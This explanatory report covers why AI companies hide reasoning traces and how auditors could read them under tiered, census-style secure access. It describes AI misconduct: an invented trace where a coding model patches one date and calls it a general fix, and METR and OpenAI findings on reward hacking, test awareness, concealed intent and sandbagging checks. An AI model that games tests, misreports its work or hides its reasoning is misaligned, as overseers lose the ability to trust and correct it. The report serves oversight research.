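# Tiered access for auditors to the hidden reasoning of AI models

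## What hidden reasoning is and why companies withhold it

Since late 2024, the most capable AI systems on sale have been reasoning models, which are language models that write out their working, often at length, before they answer. This raw text is called the model's reasoning trace, or chain of thought. It can show why a model took an action, and occasionally it shows the model cheating. Most of the companies that sell these models withhold the readable trace and give customers a summary or nothing, so an outsider checking a company's claims about its model lacks some of the best evidence. One remedy would be to let auditors read traces under controlled conditions, with the amount they see depending on the question they have to answer. An auditor here means a person or body outside the company that examines its models or safety claims and reports on them.

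### How a model produces a trace

A language model builds text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, and each new token depends on the text before it. A reasoning model writes out its working before it answers. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, a guide for developers who use the company's Claude models, the model restates the problem, tries approaches, checks intermediate results and abandons paths that fail. This extra writing helps because the answer depends on it, as it would on any earlier text.

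OpenAI brought the method to market with its o1 model in September 2024. It trained o1 by reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and training strengthens whatever led to good results. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reports that o1 averaged 74% on the AIME, a qualifying exam for the US mathematics olympiad, compared with 12% for its earlier GPT-4o. Traces now run from a few hundred tokens to tens of thousands, according to OpenAI's current developer guide. A model that works as an agent, searching the web or editing files, also writes reasoning between actions, so the trace of a long job is scattered through the record of what the model did.

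A trace summary is the shortened or rewritten version of a model's reasoning that a company shows to users. In the invented example below, a programmer has asked a coding model to make a failing test pass.

| Reasoning trace | Trace summary |
|---|---|
| Test fails on 29 Feb 2024. The function has no leap-year rule at all. Proper fix means rewriting the calendar logic, and three other files call it. Wait, the test only ever checks this one date. If I return the right value for that date and leave the rest, it passes. 2028 will still break. They probably won't check. Do that and describe it as leap-year handling. | I'm looking at why the date test fails. The function doesn't deal with 29 February correctly, so I'm updating it to handle the leap-year case and confirming that the test passes. |

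Almost everything in the summary is true, but it omits the proper fix that the model considered and didn't make, the fact that the code will fail again in 2028, and the model's decision to describe a patch for one date as a general fix. A programmer who saw only the summary would probably accept the work. Many traces contain nothing like this, and summarizing them removes only repetition and dead ends. But someone who reads only summaries can't tell which kind of trace they came from. *Making AI's Thinking More Transparent*, a 2025 commentary from Asimov's Addendum, points out that outsiders have few tools for assessing how faithful a summary is to its trace.

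### The reasons OpenAI gave

OpenAI explained its decision to hide o1's traces in a short passage of the launch post. The company hoped to monitor traces for bad behaviour, such as signs that the model was manipulating its user. This required the model to be free to write its reasoning unaltered, so OpenAI would not train the trace to comply with its policies or to please users. A trace without this training may contain text that OpenAI would never allow in a product, and the company did not want to show users such text. It also listed "competitive advantage" among the factors it had weighed, without elaborating. OpenAI conceded that the decision had disadvantages, and tried to partly make up for them by providing a model-written summary of the trace and training o1 to repeat any useful ideas from the trace in its answer.

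Monitoring and unsafe content are two parts of one argument for withholding traces. If a company cleans up its traces, they become unreliable for monitoring, but if it doesn't, they contain material it would rather not publish. Later research supports the first part. OpenAI found that frontier reasoning models often state their intentions outright, even writing "Let's hack" before subverting a task, and that strong training pressure on the trace can teach a model to hide its intent while it continues to misbehave. The industry has since adopted the argument as a common position. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, declines to recommend public disclosure of traces, so that developers feel no outside pressure to "sanitize" them.

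The argument assumes that a company that showed its traces would give in to that pressure. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, took that risk in early 2025 by showing every user the full trace of its R1 model, and the feature proved very popular. Other people have suggested more ordinary motives for hiding traces. When Google replaced the raw traces of Gemini 2.5 Pro with summaries in 2025, its product manager Logan Kilpatrick called the change "purely cosmetic" and said that very few people read the traces in the Gemini app. VentureBeat's *Google's Gemini transparency cut leaves enterprise developers debugging blind* also quotes Subbarao Kambhampati, an AI professor at Arizona State University, who offered what he called a cynical explanation, that OpenAI may have realised people would notice how incoherent the raw text was. He said R1 wrote 30 pages of "pseudo-English" to solve a simple planning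 problem.

### What companies show in late 2026

The large American developers used to differ more in how they handled reasoning traces, but their current documentation shows that they have converged. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 returned its full trace to any developer. The company moved to summaries with the Claude 4 models, though Anthropic's *Extended thinking*, as it stood in October 2025, still invited customers who needed the full text in "rare cases" to contact the sales team. Google removed raw traces from its programming interface first and later from AI Studio, its workbench for developers. The sources for Google are Google's *Gemini thinking* and a Japanese-language guide, Google's *Gemini が考えています*. One source for open-weight models, whose makers publish the model file for anyone to run, is OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss*.

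| Developer and models | What a paying developer gets by default | What the developer can switch on | Raw trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-6.2 Astra | The answer, no reasoning text | A summary; OpenAI may first require the organisation to verify itself | Not available |
| Anthropic, Claude Fable 5.2 | The answer and an empty reasoning field | A summary, which a different model writes | Not available under any setting |
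| Google, Gemini 3 series | The answer only | A summary | Not available |
| Open-weight models such as DeepSeek R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss | Full trace, unless the host of the model filters it | Not needed | Available to whoever runs the model |

Developers of open-weight models can do little to withhold reasoning, because anyone who runs a model on their own machine has access to every token it generates. OpenAI documents how to handle raw reasoning traces for its open-weight gpt-oss models but withholds the traces of the models it hosts.

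Customers of all three companies pay for traces they cannot read. Anthropic charges for the full reasoning even when it returns none of it, and warns that the billed token count will not match the visible text. In long conversations, the customer may even hold the trace in encrypted form and send it back so that the model can continue its reasoning.

OpenAI's o1 post in 2024 mentioned competitive advantage in only two words, but two years later both OpenAI and Anthropic have built mechanisms to keep rivals from getting at the reasoning. OpenAI discards the sealed packets when a customer switches to another model family or passes them to another organisation, and from GPT-6.2 onwards also when someone has edited the earlier conversation. It describes these rules as part of its safeguards against distillation. Anthropic's newest models may refuse a request to reproduce their reasoning in an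 answer, and these refusals have their own category, "reasoning_extraction".

### Distillation and the dispute of September 2026

Distillation means training one model on the outputs or reasoning traces of a stronger one. Developers routinely do this with their own models to get a small, cheap model that performs nearly as well as a large one. Reasoning traces are more useful for this than answers alone. Anthropic's guide gives the example of finding the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462. A model trained only on the answer, 21, learns one fact. The trace also shows that dividing 1071 by 462 leaves a remainder of 147, dividing 462 by 147 leaves 21, and 21 divides 147 exactly. A model that learns to imitate those steps can find the greatest common divisor of other pairs of numbers.

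Step-by-step reasoning is also the most expensive capability to build and the one in which American laboratories have the clearest lead, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use*. A Frontier Model Forum brief describes how a rival that collects enough questions, reasoning traces and answers can fine-tune its own model on them. However, Kambhampati and colleagues point to experiments in which models trained on false traces with correct answers learned to solve problems as well as models trained on carefully curated traces. If that held for frontier models, the hidden traces would be less valuable than the companies suppose.

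The US government's allegations suggest that rivals are particularly interested in models' reasoning. On 8 September 2026, the NSA, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued a joint advisory accusing six Chinese companies (DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI) of distilling American models on an industrial scale. According to SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026), the agencies alleged that the companies had used fraudulent accounts and a grey market of resellers to extract billions of tokens across millions of exchanges since at least late 2024. The agencies also said that Z.AI took billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to develop its own models' chain-of-thought reasoning.

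The advisory also describes a technique in which distillers give a model its finished answer and ask it to describe how it might have got there. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* calls this a way to extract hidden traces, but the prompt produces a reconstruction, which may differ from the original trace. Hiding traces has therefore not stopped distillation, by the agencies' account, though it has probably left distillers with poorer material. The technique was unnecessary for Claude 3.7, one of the models that DeepSeek allegedly targeted, because Anthropic was already providing that model's full traces.

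The agencies wrote that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness". SecureWorld notes that the agencies offered this as an inference, without direct evidence of state direction.

Beijing rejected the charge. Foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning urged Washington to refrain from "unfounded accusations or smears" and credited China's progress to its own technological strength, according to ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026). In Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), a commerce ministry spokesperson calls distillation a common and neutral technique, says some American firms have disclosed distilling Chinese models on a large scale, and accuses the United States of double standards. The ministry offered talks and threatened "resolute countermeasures" if Washington acted against Chinese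 firms.

The two governments are partly arguing about different things. The American agencies accept distillation as a technique but object to doing it through false accounts in breach of the providers' terms. The Chinese commerce ministry defended the technique but, in Xinhua's report, did not address the false accounts. None of the six companies responded to The Next Web's requests for comment.

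A distiller can look a lot like a legitimate user, which creates a problem for auditors. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* gives a sample prompt that asks for data analysis with "complete and transparent reasoning". The prompt is harmless when sent once, but Anthropic became suspicious because variations of it arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts. A large safety test might also send many similar prompts and ask for reasoning each time. The US agencies recognized part of this problem. They advised providers to degrade their answers to suspected distillers without telling them, for instance by reducing the depth of reasoning, but to inform safety researchers and outside evaluators of any such change.

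### Three audiences for traces

That advice already treats some outsiders differently from others, and the case for seeing traces depends on who wants to see them. The public has a general interest in understanding systems that affect it. But the objections to disclosure are strongest for publication, because rival developers and journalists looking for embarrassing quotes could read the traces too.

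Customers have a more practical claim to the traces, because they pay for them and build products on the answers. When Google withdrew raw traces, one developer on its forum complained that they could no longer diagnose faults. Kilpatrick's reply in *Massive Regression* acknowledged that raw traces might eventually become "a critical requirement of all AI systems". But competitors can open accounts too, so any traces a company gives to all its customers are also available to competitors who want to distill its model.

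Auditors are few, and a company can identify them, bind them by contract and show them unpleasant text without harming them. An auditor's report may still embarrass the company, so it has some temptation to tidy the traces, but much less than if every trace were public. Of OpenAI's original reasons for withholding traces, competitive advantage applies most strongly to auditors, because each additional reader might leak what they read. But OpenAI also argued for leaving traces untrained so that somebody could monitor them. At present the company that made the model usually does the monitoring, and people who have to rely on its safety claims have good reason to want a second reader.

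Statistical offices have a similar problem with census returns, because researchers need individual records that the offices have promised to keep secret. The offices usually let approved researchers work with the records in a secure research environment, which is a controlled room or remote workspace, but not take them away. Before any table or figure leaves, someone reviews it for confidential material, a step called output checking. Applied to AI, this would mean that auditors read the reasoning traces inside such an environment and take out only checked findings. For each kind of audit, an access tier would set who may enter, what they see and what they may take out.

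## How census and health data are opened to outside researchers

Census data is most useful to researchers in its original form, with one row per person or firm and every answer intact. But a stranger could often identify the person or firm in a row even without the name, and a leak would make people less willing to answer the next survey. Over the past two decades, statistical offices and health services have found several ways to let outside researchers work on the records despite these risks.

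### The Five Safes

Many of these arrangements use a checklist called the Five Safes. In early 2003 the board of the UK Office for National Statistics considered a proposal to let academics analyse confidential records in a virtual research data centre. The proposal grouped decisions about access under four headings: projects, people, settings and outputs. A fifth heading, data, was added later. The checklist has since spread well beyond statistics. In 2026 the UK government put the Five Safes at the centre of its new guidance on human genomic data, according to Progress Educational Trust's *UK Biobank accepts data security recommendations* (2026). The questions below are adapted from the framework's website, Five Safes.

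| Element | Question to settle | Typical control |
|---|---|---|
| Safe projects | Is this a lawful, ethical and sensible use of the data? | A committee reviews the proposal |
| Safe people | Will the researchers handle the data properly? | Vetting, training and a signed undertaking |
| Safe data | Could a reader identify someone from the records themselves? | Staff remove names and blur rare details |
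| Safe settings | Does the place of work prevent misuse and mistakes? | A locked room or remote desktop without internet |
| Safe outputs | Could the results give away anything confidential? | Staff check each result before release |

Projects, people and settings are management problems, while data and outputs are statistical ones. According to the Five Safes site, a designer can work on each control separately but has to judge all five together, because a weak control may be acceptable if the others are strong. When an agency puts a file online for anyone to download, it gives up control over people, projects and settings, so it has to alter the data until they are harmless. If it lets only vetted researchers use the data in a locked room, it can leave them almost unaltered. The framework doesn't specify how strong any control must be, so two organisations can both follow it and offer very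 different protection.

### One project in a US research data center

The strictest arrangement in common use is the Federal Statistical Research Data Center, a secure room where outsiders analyse confidential US government records. There are 37, according to the Census Bureau's web page *Federal Statistical Research Data Centers* (last revised February 2026). When the twentieth opened in Wisconsin in 2015, the network had about 700 researchers working on more than 200 projects (Census Bureau, 2015).

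Suppose an economist wants to know whether small manufacturers that lose a big customer cut wages or cut jobs. They write a proposal that names the datasets, the methods and any outside data they want to add. Reviewers assess whether the project is feasible, has scientific merit and will benefit the Census Bureau's own programmes. The benefit requirement comes from Title 13, the law that makes census answers confidential and lets the bureau swear in outsiders only to help with its work. To meet this requirement, the economist might promise to test how reliably the bureau's files track the same firm from year to year.

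Researchers must then pass a background investigation. The Census Bureau's *Researcher Handbook* (2026) also requires them to have lived in the United States for at least three of the past five years. Those who pass receive Special Sworn Status, which makes them liable to the same penalties as the bureau's employees. Disclosing confidential information can bring a fine of up to $250,000, five years in prison, or both, and researchers must keep the information secret for life.

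The economist can then use the room. Its terminals have no hard drives and connect to the bureau's servers, and no census or tax files are kept on site. Researchers may not bring in laptops or memory sticks, or use the internet. They also must not hold the door for a colleague who forgot a badge, take handwritten notes out of the room, or tell a co-author outside the direction of an uncleared result. Browsing the data out of curiosity is a crime. Phones are allowed as long as nobody makes calls or goes online, so little would physically stop someone from photographing a screen. The bureau relies on the oath and the threat of prison to prevent that. Some projects qualify for remote access.

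The economist submits results with supporting statistics and a memo about the underlying samples. Bureau staff then check the output. They prefer estimates from statistical models to large tables, and they keep a running total of everything a project has released so that nobody can avoid extra scrutiny by splitting up a request. According to the handbook, researchers should allow at least six weeks for a typical release and at least one week for computer code. Researchers who only need to report whether an effect is positive or negative and whether it is statistically significant can use a faster route. The bureau holds back the last results until the economist has certified what benefits the project delivered.

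Fees vary by site and by dataset, and a researcher who moves to another university may have to pay more. The US National Science Foundation hosts a federal catalogue that lists fee information for each of its 1,498 datasets. For example, restricted records from the national drug-use survey carry a charge, while a file on employers' health insurance is free.

### From public tables to the secure room

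Most people who use census data never need a secure data room, because they can get the same answers from less sensitive data. An economist would start with published tables and move to a more restricted tier only if they couldn't answer their question with the tables.

| Tier | What the outsider gets | Who can use it | Main protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public tables | Counts and averages | Anyone | No individual rows; staff hide or adjust small counts |
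| Public-use file | A sample of individual rows, altered | Anyone | Staff remove names, merge small places and cap extreme values |
| Licensed file | More detailed rows, kept on the researcher's own computers | Approved researchers whose institution signs a contract | The contract and the threat of losing access |
| Secure room or remote workspace | The most detailed rows, which stay on the agency's servers | Vetted researchers with an approved project | Control over the workplace and over what leaves it |

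Each step down the table gives researchers more detail and the agency more work. The tiers also depend on one another, and in 2026 a dispute in Washington made the top two harder to maintain. The Census Bureau protected the 2020 census tables with differential privacy, which adds random noise to published figures. This technique guarantees that adding or removing one person's record changes the probability of any output by at most a factor of e^ε. A smaller ε means stronger privacy but noisier figures. Critics object to publishing deliberately inaccurate numbers, and a bill in Congress would ban the technique within six months of becoming law, according to The Census Project's *May 2026 Census Project Update* (2026). On 4 June the Commerce Department, which oversees the bureau, issued its own order limiting the methods for preventing disclosure, according to The Census Project's *June 2026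 Census Project Update* (2026). An agency that cannot add noise to its public figures would probably have to publish fewer of them, and more researchers would then need the secure room.

### Sending code instead of people

Many researchers need results calculated from detailed records but don't need to see the records. An agency can give them synthetic data, which are artificial rows that resemble the real ones. Statisticians first fit a model to the confidential file, estimating, for example, how earnings vary with age, industry and schooling. They then use the model to generate records of invented people. A researcher downloads these records and uses them to write and test a program. In the last step, called validation, agency staff run the finished program on the real records, check the output and send back the results.

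Without validation, synthetic data could badly mislead the economist, because it reproduces only the patterns that the statisticians put into their model. If the model left out the link between losing a customer and cutting wages, the synthetic file would not show that link, however strong it was in reality. The Census Bureau built a service of this kind around the SIPP Synthetic Beta, an artificial version of household survey answers joined to earnings and benefit records.

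OpenSAFELY applies a similar idea to the records of family doctors in England. The Bennett Institute at the University of Oxford runs it and explains its design in *The ‘Five Safes’ Framework and applying it to OpenSAFELY* (2023). For NHS data, the framework's "safe projects" requirement includes a public interest test. A researcher writes code and tries it on dummy data. The platform then runs the code where the patient records are stored. The researcher cannot browse the records and receives only summary results that trained staff have checked. OpenSAFELY also keeps a public log of everything researchers run, so a patient or journalist can see which questions people have studied with the data and read the code they used.

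This method gives strong protection, because someone who steals a password still can't see patient records. It suits researchers who know what they are looking for, but it makes exploration difficult. A researcher who gets a strange result can't open twenty records to find the cause, and has to guess, write more code and try again.

### UK Biobank's move from downloads to a platform

UK Biobank began with a looser model, the equivalent of a licensed census file. The charity recruited 500,000 volunteers between 2006 and 2010, collected their blood, measurements and medical histories, and opened the data to researchers worldwide in 2012. Approved researchers downloaded files without names or NHS numbers and worked on their own computers. Their institutions signed a contract not to share the data and to delete them when the project ended, usually after three years.

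Sequencing every volunteer's genome produced petabytes of data, which UK Biobank said would cost a research group millions of pounds a year just to store. In 2021 the charity therefore launched a remote platform where researchers could analyse the genomes without copying them. Other data could still be downloaded until mid-2024, when the platform became the default for all data. By then more than 4,000 projects had received downloads, and about 3,000 of them were still running and allowed to keep their copies.

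Some researchers accidentally published their copies of UK Biobank's data. Scientific journals encourage researchers to publish their code, and during 2025 a growing number uploaded participants' data along with it, mostly to GitHub, a site for sharing software. The Guardian found dozens of such exposures, including one with hospital diagnoses and dates for more than 400,000 people, according to Digital Health's *De-identified UK Biobank health data accidentally published online*. In *UK Biobank health data keeps ending up on GitHub*, the privacy researcher Cynddl counted 110 takedown notices from UK Biobank, covering 197 code repositories from 170 developers. UK Biobank introduced daily scans and compulsory training, and suspended a major American university over one careless researcher.

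The charity's chief executive, Rory Collins, responded to the Guardian's story by telling volunteers that after 14 years there was "no evidence of any of you being unwillingly identified" (Collins, 2026). This is less reassuring than it sounds, because anyone who matched a record to a person would have little reason to report it. The newspaper's example of a match had relied on the volunteer's cooperation.

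### The sale listings of April 2026

The platform was supposed to stop copies of the data from circulating outside UK Biobank's control. On 14 April 2026 an anonymous researcher, apparently in China, emailed to say that someone was selling UK Biobank data on Xianyu, Alibaba's second-hand marketplace. Staff found more than 160 listings that mentioned the study. Nearly all offered either help with analysis or statistics that were already public, but three seemed to offer participants' records, and one of those advertised data on all 500,000 participants. Alibaba took the listings down, and UK Biobank believes that nobody bought anything.

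In a report published by UK Biobank (2026), its Oversight Committee traced two of the listings to borrowed accounts. At the Second Xiangya Hospital, a postgraduate who was not registered on the project used a colleague's login, and at Tongji Hospital a temporary employee did the same. The third remains unexplained because a screenshot in the listing came from one hospital's project and the dataset behind it came from another's. The committee warned that it relied heavily on what the institutions told it and could verify little independently.

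UK Biobank had marked its own files as non-downloadable, but researchers could still download files they had created themselves, since they needed their results. There was no check on whether these files contained results or a table of participants. The charity believes that in all three cases the sellers modified the data and exported them as their own work, so they did not have to defeat the platform's security.

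UK Biobank knew that its platform lacked output checking. In 2025 it had agreed with NHS England and the government to keep family doctors' records off the platform until checking was in place. Two months before the listings came to light, it published a tender notice, *“Airlock” Output Checking System* (2026), for a company to build an automated checker. In March the campaign group medConfidential complained in *Annex 4 UK Biobank* (2026) that UK Biobank claimed to run a secure research environment "seemingly without output checking". Nearly 5,000 researchers used the platform each month, and UK Biobank estimated that checking their files by hand would take more than 80 full-time staff, so it chose to wait for software and kept the platform open in the meantime.

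On paper, the charity followed the Five Safes throughout. But its measure for "safe outputs" was a review of researchers' publications, which takes place after the files have left. Its measure for "safe people" was vetting, but the people who logged in were not always the ones it had vetted. Inoue (2026), in *Ethics of Health Data Infrastructures*, argues from the incident that review before access is not enough and that a data holder must keep supervising use afterwards.

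Even so, UK Biobank was much better placed with the platform than it had been with downloads. It shut the platform to every user on the morning of 23 April, and it had logs going back to mid-2024 to search. It cannot shut off access to copies on other people's computers, and around 700 institutions whose contracts had ended had still not confirmed deleting theirs. UK Biobank did not detect the sale under either system, and the committee's independent risk expert noted that it might never have known without the tip-off.

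The shutdown to close the gap interrupted theses and funded projects. In *UKB-RAP* (Collins, 2026), UK Biobank promised a phased return from September, at first without any downloads of results, then with limited manual checks, and by early 2027 with an automated system. The platform was still closed at the end of September. On 22 October Collins announced that an outside security firm had approved it, but UK Biobank was still waiting for permission from the government and the bodies that control health records, according to Caixin's *闲鱼泄露健康数据事件溯源 英国生物银行将加强审查* (November 2026). A staged reopening is on the agenda for a users' meeting on 16 December, according to the University of Manchester's *UoM UK Biobank Users Dec meeting*.

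The volunteers have been more forgiving than the charity feared. By 22 May, 158 of the roughly 425,000 it could contact had confirmed that they were withdrawing.

A US research data center would very probably have stopped these exports, because its staff examine every result before release. This is feasible partly because the center serves far fewer people than UK Biobank and makes them wait six weeks. OpenSAFELY would not have given anyone using the borrowed accounts a patient table to copy. An audit of an AI company would involve perhaps a few dozen readers, so reviewing every result should be manageable, as it was not for UK Biobank.

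### How reasoning traces differ from these records

Census secrecy protects the people and businesses described in the records, but researchers seldom need to know who they are. An economist, for example, may want to learn about manufacturers in general. The bureau can therefore remove the names and release an average without revealing anything confidential or changing the finding. In a reasoning trace, the company's secret is the reasoning itself, which is also what the auditor needs to read, so the company can't remove the secret and still give the auditor what they need. Traces from real conversations may also contain customers' private details, which the company has to protect as well.

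Reasoning traces are in one respect easier to share than medical records. One leaked diagnosis can harm a patient for life, but a rival would need a great many traces to distill a model. Limiting how much text an auditor can take away would therefore remove much of the commercial risk, although a single trace could still do damage if it contained something such as instructions for a weapon.

Traces are also free text, which data holders are especially wary of sharing. UK Biobank never releases unedited text from medical records, even to vetted researchers, because a doctor's passing remark may identify a patient in a way that no rule anticipated. The usual checks on statistical results depend on how many people each number represents, so they can't be applied to a paragraph of text. Yet an auditor's best evidence may be one paragraph, since an average over ten thousand traces would hide a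 single event like the coding model's decision to mislabel its leap-year patch. Census law goes further and permits only statistical uses, so researchers may not use the data to make decisions about any particular person or business.

Code-only access like OpenSAFELY's would still suit some questions, such as how often references to being tested appear in a model's reasoning. But somebody first has to read a fair number of traces to learn how those references are worded.

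The largest difference is that an AI company would be opening its records to people who are judging it. The Census Bureau has little to fear from a study of manufacturers' wages, and its rules reflect that. No outsider has a right to enter, the project must benefit the bureau, and staff will not release results outside the approved topic. An AI company that copied those rules could turn away critical auditors and suppress anything the others found outside their approved topic. For example, an auditor approved to study cheating on coding tasks could not report that the model was deceiving users.

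When federal law requires someone to audit, inspect or investigate the Census Bureau, the bureau can give that person the same sworn status as a researcher. Since the law already requires the audit, the oath determines only what the auditor must keep secret. AI audits would similarly need someone other than the company to decide who gets access, as EU law already provides for vetted researchers who study large online platforms.

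An organisation can investigate itself honestly. UK Biobank's committee apologised, criticised the charity's executives for telling the board too slowly and published the details. But the committee's chair also chaired the charity's audit and risk committee, and its secretary was the charity's general counsel. An AI company with competitors and shareholders would have stronger reasons to protect itself, and it controls the evidence. Unlike a statistical office, it might gain from altering its records before outsiders see them, so its auditors would also need a way to confirm that the traces they are given are the ones the model wrote.

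## What an auditor can learn from reasoning traces

An auditor can usually find out what a model did from its answers and actions. Traces help the auditor learn what these don't show, such as whether a model that failed a test was trying to pass it. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, has read raw traces from several OpenAI models since 2025. Its reports are among the best public records of what an outsider finds in such traces.

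### GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max

METR evaluated GPT-5 before its release in August 2025 to judge whether it, or a somewhat better successor, could cause a catastrophic loss of control. The judgement rested largely on how well GPT-5 did on software tasks, so it would have been worthless if the model had been sandbagging (deliberately doing worse than it can). A program that a model broke on purpose may look the same as one it got wrong by accident, so METR used an AI system to review GPT-5's traces. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), the review helped it conclude that GPT-5 was probably not sandbagging, and also detected many cases of cheating. In at least one trace, the model recognised that it was working on a METR task.

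METR could not have learned without the trace that the model recognized who was testing it, because a model can know this and still write the same code. The conclusion about sandbagging also depended on traces. Detecting the cheating probably depended on them less, since someone who reads a program can often see that it looks up an answer instead of calculating it.

In November 2025, METR spent about two weeks evaluating a coding model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and reviewed 81 transcripts with visible reasoning. In 30 of them, the model had an opportunity to blackmail someone, leak secrets or let a person die, and METR staff read these themselves. The other 51 came from tests of how models might subvert oversight (20) and from AI research tasks (31). An automated reader based on GPT-5 screened these 51 for sandbagging and flagged seven, but staff found that all seven were false alarms.

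The model never took the harmful action in those 30 runs, but in one of them its trace shows that it considered whether to let a trapped executive die before deciding against it. An auditor who saw only the model's actions would have recorded a pass without knowing about this deliberation.

The traces also contained some strange language. In one, the model wrote that some solutions might be invalid "due to banned crates or code illusions". Crates are packages in the Rust programming language, but "code illusions" has no settled meaning, and METR doesn't define it in its report. METR had seen more of this non-standard language in GPT-5. An auditor who reads traces for intent has to allow for such phrases, which is a good reason to have a person check what an automated reader flags.

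In a separate search for cheating, METR used an automated reader that flagged 27 of 385 runs, and staff confirmed 14. The search probably made little use of reasoning traces, because METR wrote that it still hoped to analyse them across its main evaluations in future. METR's headline figure is the model's time horizon, the length of task (measured by how long a skilled person needs) that the model completes half the time. Counting the 14 runs as failures lowered METR's estimate from about 3 hours 48 minutes to 2 hours 45 minutes.

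In both evaluations, METR relied on OpenAI's word about training, which it could not see in the traces. METR asked whether training might have taught GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to hide its intentions, and OpenAI replied that it had put no direct pressure on the model to conceal misaligned reasoning. METR assumed this was true and wrote that it had not verified it.

### GPT-5.6 Sol

When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, OpenAI provided the final model, a "railfree" version, access to raw traces, a setup guide and updated answers to a questionnaire about its safety claims. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same software. It defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test or using methods that the task forbids. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer. In another, it used its intermediate submissions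 to learn about the hidden tests.

METR calculated Sol's time horizon under different rules for counting these attempts, and the estimates varied so much that it didn't consider any of them robust.

| Treatment of detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's standard rule | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
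| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Far beyond what the tasks can reliably measure |

The standard rule probably understates Sol's ability, because the model might have solved some of those tasks honestly. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that matter most. METR relied instead on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend, and judged that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models and could not fully automate AI research.

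METR doesn't report how many of the cheating attempts it found through traces. The two examples above would also be visible in a full record of Sol's actions. Traces are needed for findings such as METR's observation that Sol was well aware of its situation and reasoned about the test environment. Some of the evidence that Sol concealed misbehaviour came from incidents inside OpenAI that the company's own monitoring had caught and that the company chose to share. Even complete traces would not have settled Sol's time horizon, because they can show that an attempt was a cheat but not whether an honest attempt would have succeeded.

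The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release, reports in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* that it found cheating in all of its capability evaluations.

### What traces add to a record of actions

METR didn't repeat its searches with the traces removed, so its evaluations don't measure how much an auditor would miss without them. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (December 2025) directly compares detection with and without traces. Monitorability is how well a reader of a model's traces and actions can detect a given kind of behaviour. OpenAI built 13 evaluations covering 24 test environments, using the designs below.

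| Design | What the researchers set up | What the automated reader had to work out |
|---|---|---|
| Intervention | They changed one thing in the task, for example by adding a hint | Whether the change was the reason the model behaved differently |
| Process | They chose problems with few possible solutions, and experts listed them | Which steps the model had taken |
| Outcome property | They chose tasks where they could reliably tell whether the model had, say, cheated | Whether the model had cheated |

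The researchers then gave the automated reader only the trace, only the actions and final answer, or everything. The accompanying paper, *Monitoring Monitorability*, scores each reader by multiplying the share of true cases it catches by the share of innocent cases it leaves alone. A reader that catches 80% of cheating and wrongly flags 10% of honest runs scores 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. A reader that flags every run catches all the cheating but scores zero because it leaves no honest runs alone.

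In almost every setting, automated readers with the trace did substantially better than those with only actions and answers. Models that reasoned for longer were generally easier to monitor. Readers also improved with more computing time, and improved faster if they could see the trace. The main exception was a test of sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with its user, where monitorability was very low. OpenAI cautioned that its scenarios may be unrealistic and that models may recognise them as tests.

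In one experiment, researchers asked a model follow-up questions after it had answered, such as whether it had done anything "sketchy", while its original trace was still in context. The new answers helped the reader a little, but the traces the model produced while answering helped more. Auditors who can question the model therefore learn things they couldn't learn from an archive of old traces alone.

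OpenAI wanted to compare its models with other companies' but could get full traces for only some of them, so it used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a small DeepSeek model and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking. An auditor with access to several companies' traces could make the comparison that OpenAI couldn't. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) publicly released most of the datasets and the scoring code in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, but outsiders still lack the traces.

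### How many traces an auditor needs

Some behaviours are common enough that a small sample will reveal them. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, reports in *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* that GPT-5 took covert actions in an average of 2.46% of runs across 24 environments, compared with 5.12% for OpenAI's earlier o3 model. At GPT-5's rate, an auditor who reads about 120 runs has a 95% chance of seeing at least one case.

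Rare behaviours are much harder to rule out. If a behaviour appears in a share p of a model's traces, the chance that an auditor finds no case in n randomly chosen traces is (1 − p)^n. This chance falls to 5% when n is roughly 3/p, so an auditor who finds no case in n traces can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3/n.

If the readers missed nothing, METR's 81 transcripts without a sign of sandbagging would give an upper bound of 3/81, or about 3.7%, on the share of traces that contain sandbagging reasoning. But in an earlier test, METR's automated reader caught only 79% of artificial examples of such reasoning. With a reader that catches a share s of cases, an auditor needs 3/(s × p) traces to set an upper bound of p. If METR's reader caught the same share in the 51 transcripts it screened as in the test, the bound rises to about 4.3%. Even this figure doesn't describe ordinary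 use, because the transcripts came from a few chosen scenarios and two versions of the model. METR called the sample very limited.

The numbers grow quickly for rarer behaviours. The last column below assumes that a person needs five minutes per trace and never misses a case.

| Rate to rule out | Traces needed, perfect reader | Traces needed, reader that catches 80% | Human reading time, perfect reader |
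|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 375 | 25 hours |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 3,750 | 250 hours |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 37,500 | 2,500 hours |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 3,000,000 | 3,750,000 | 250,000 hours |

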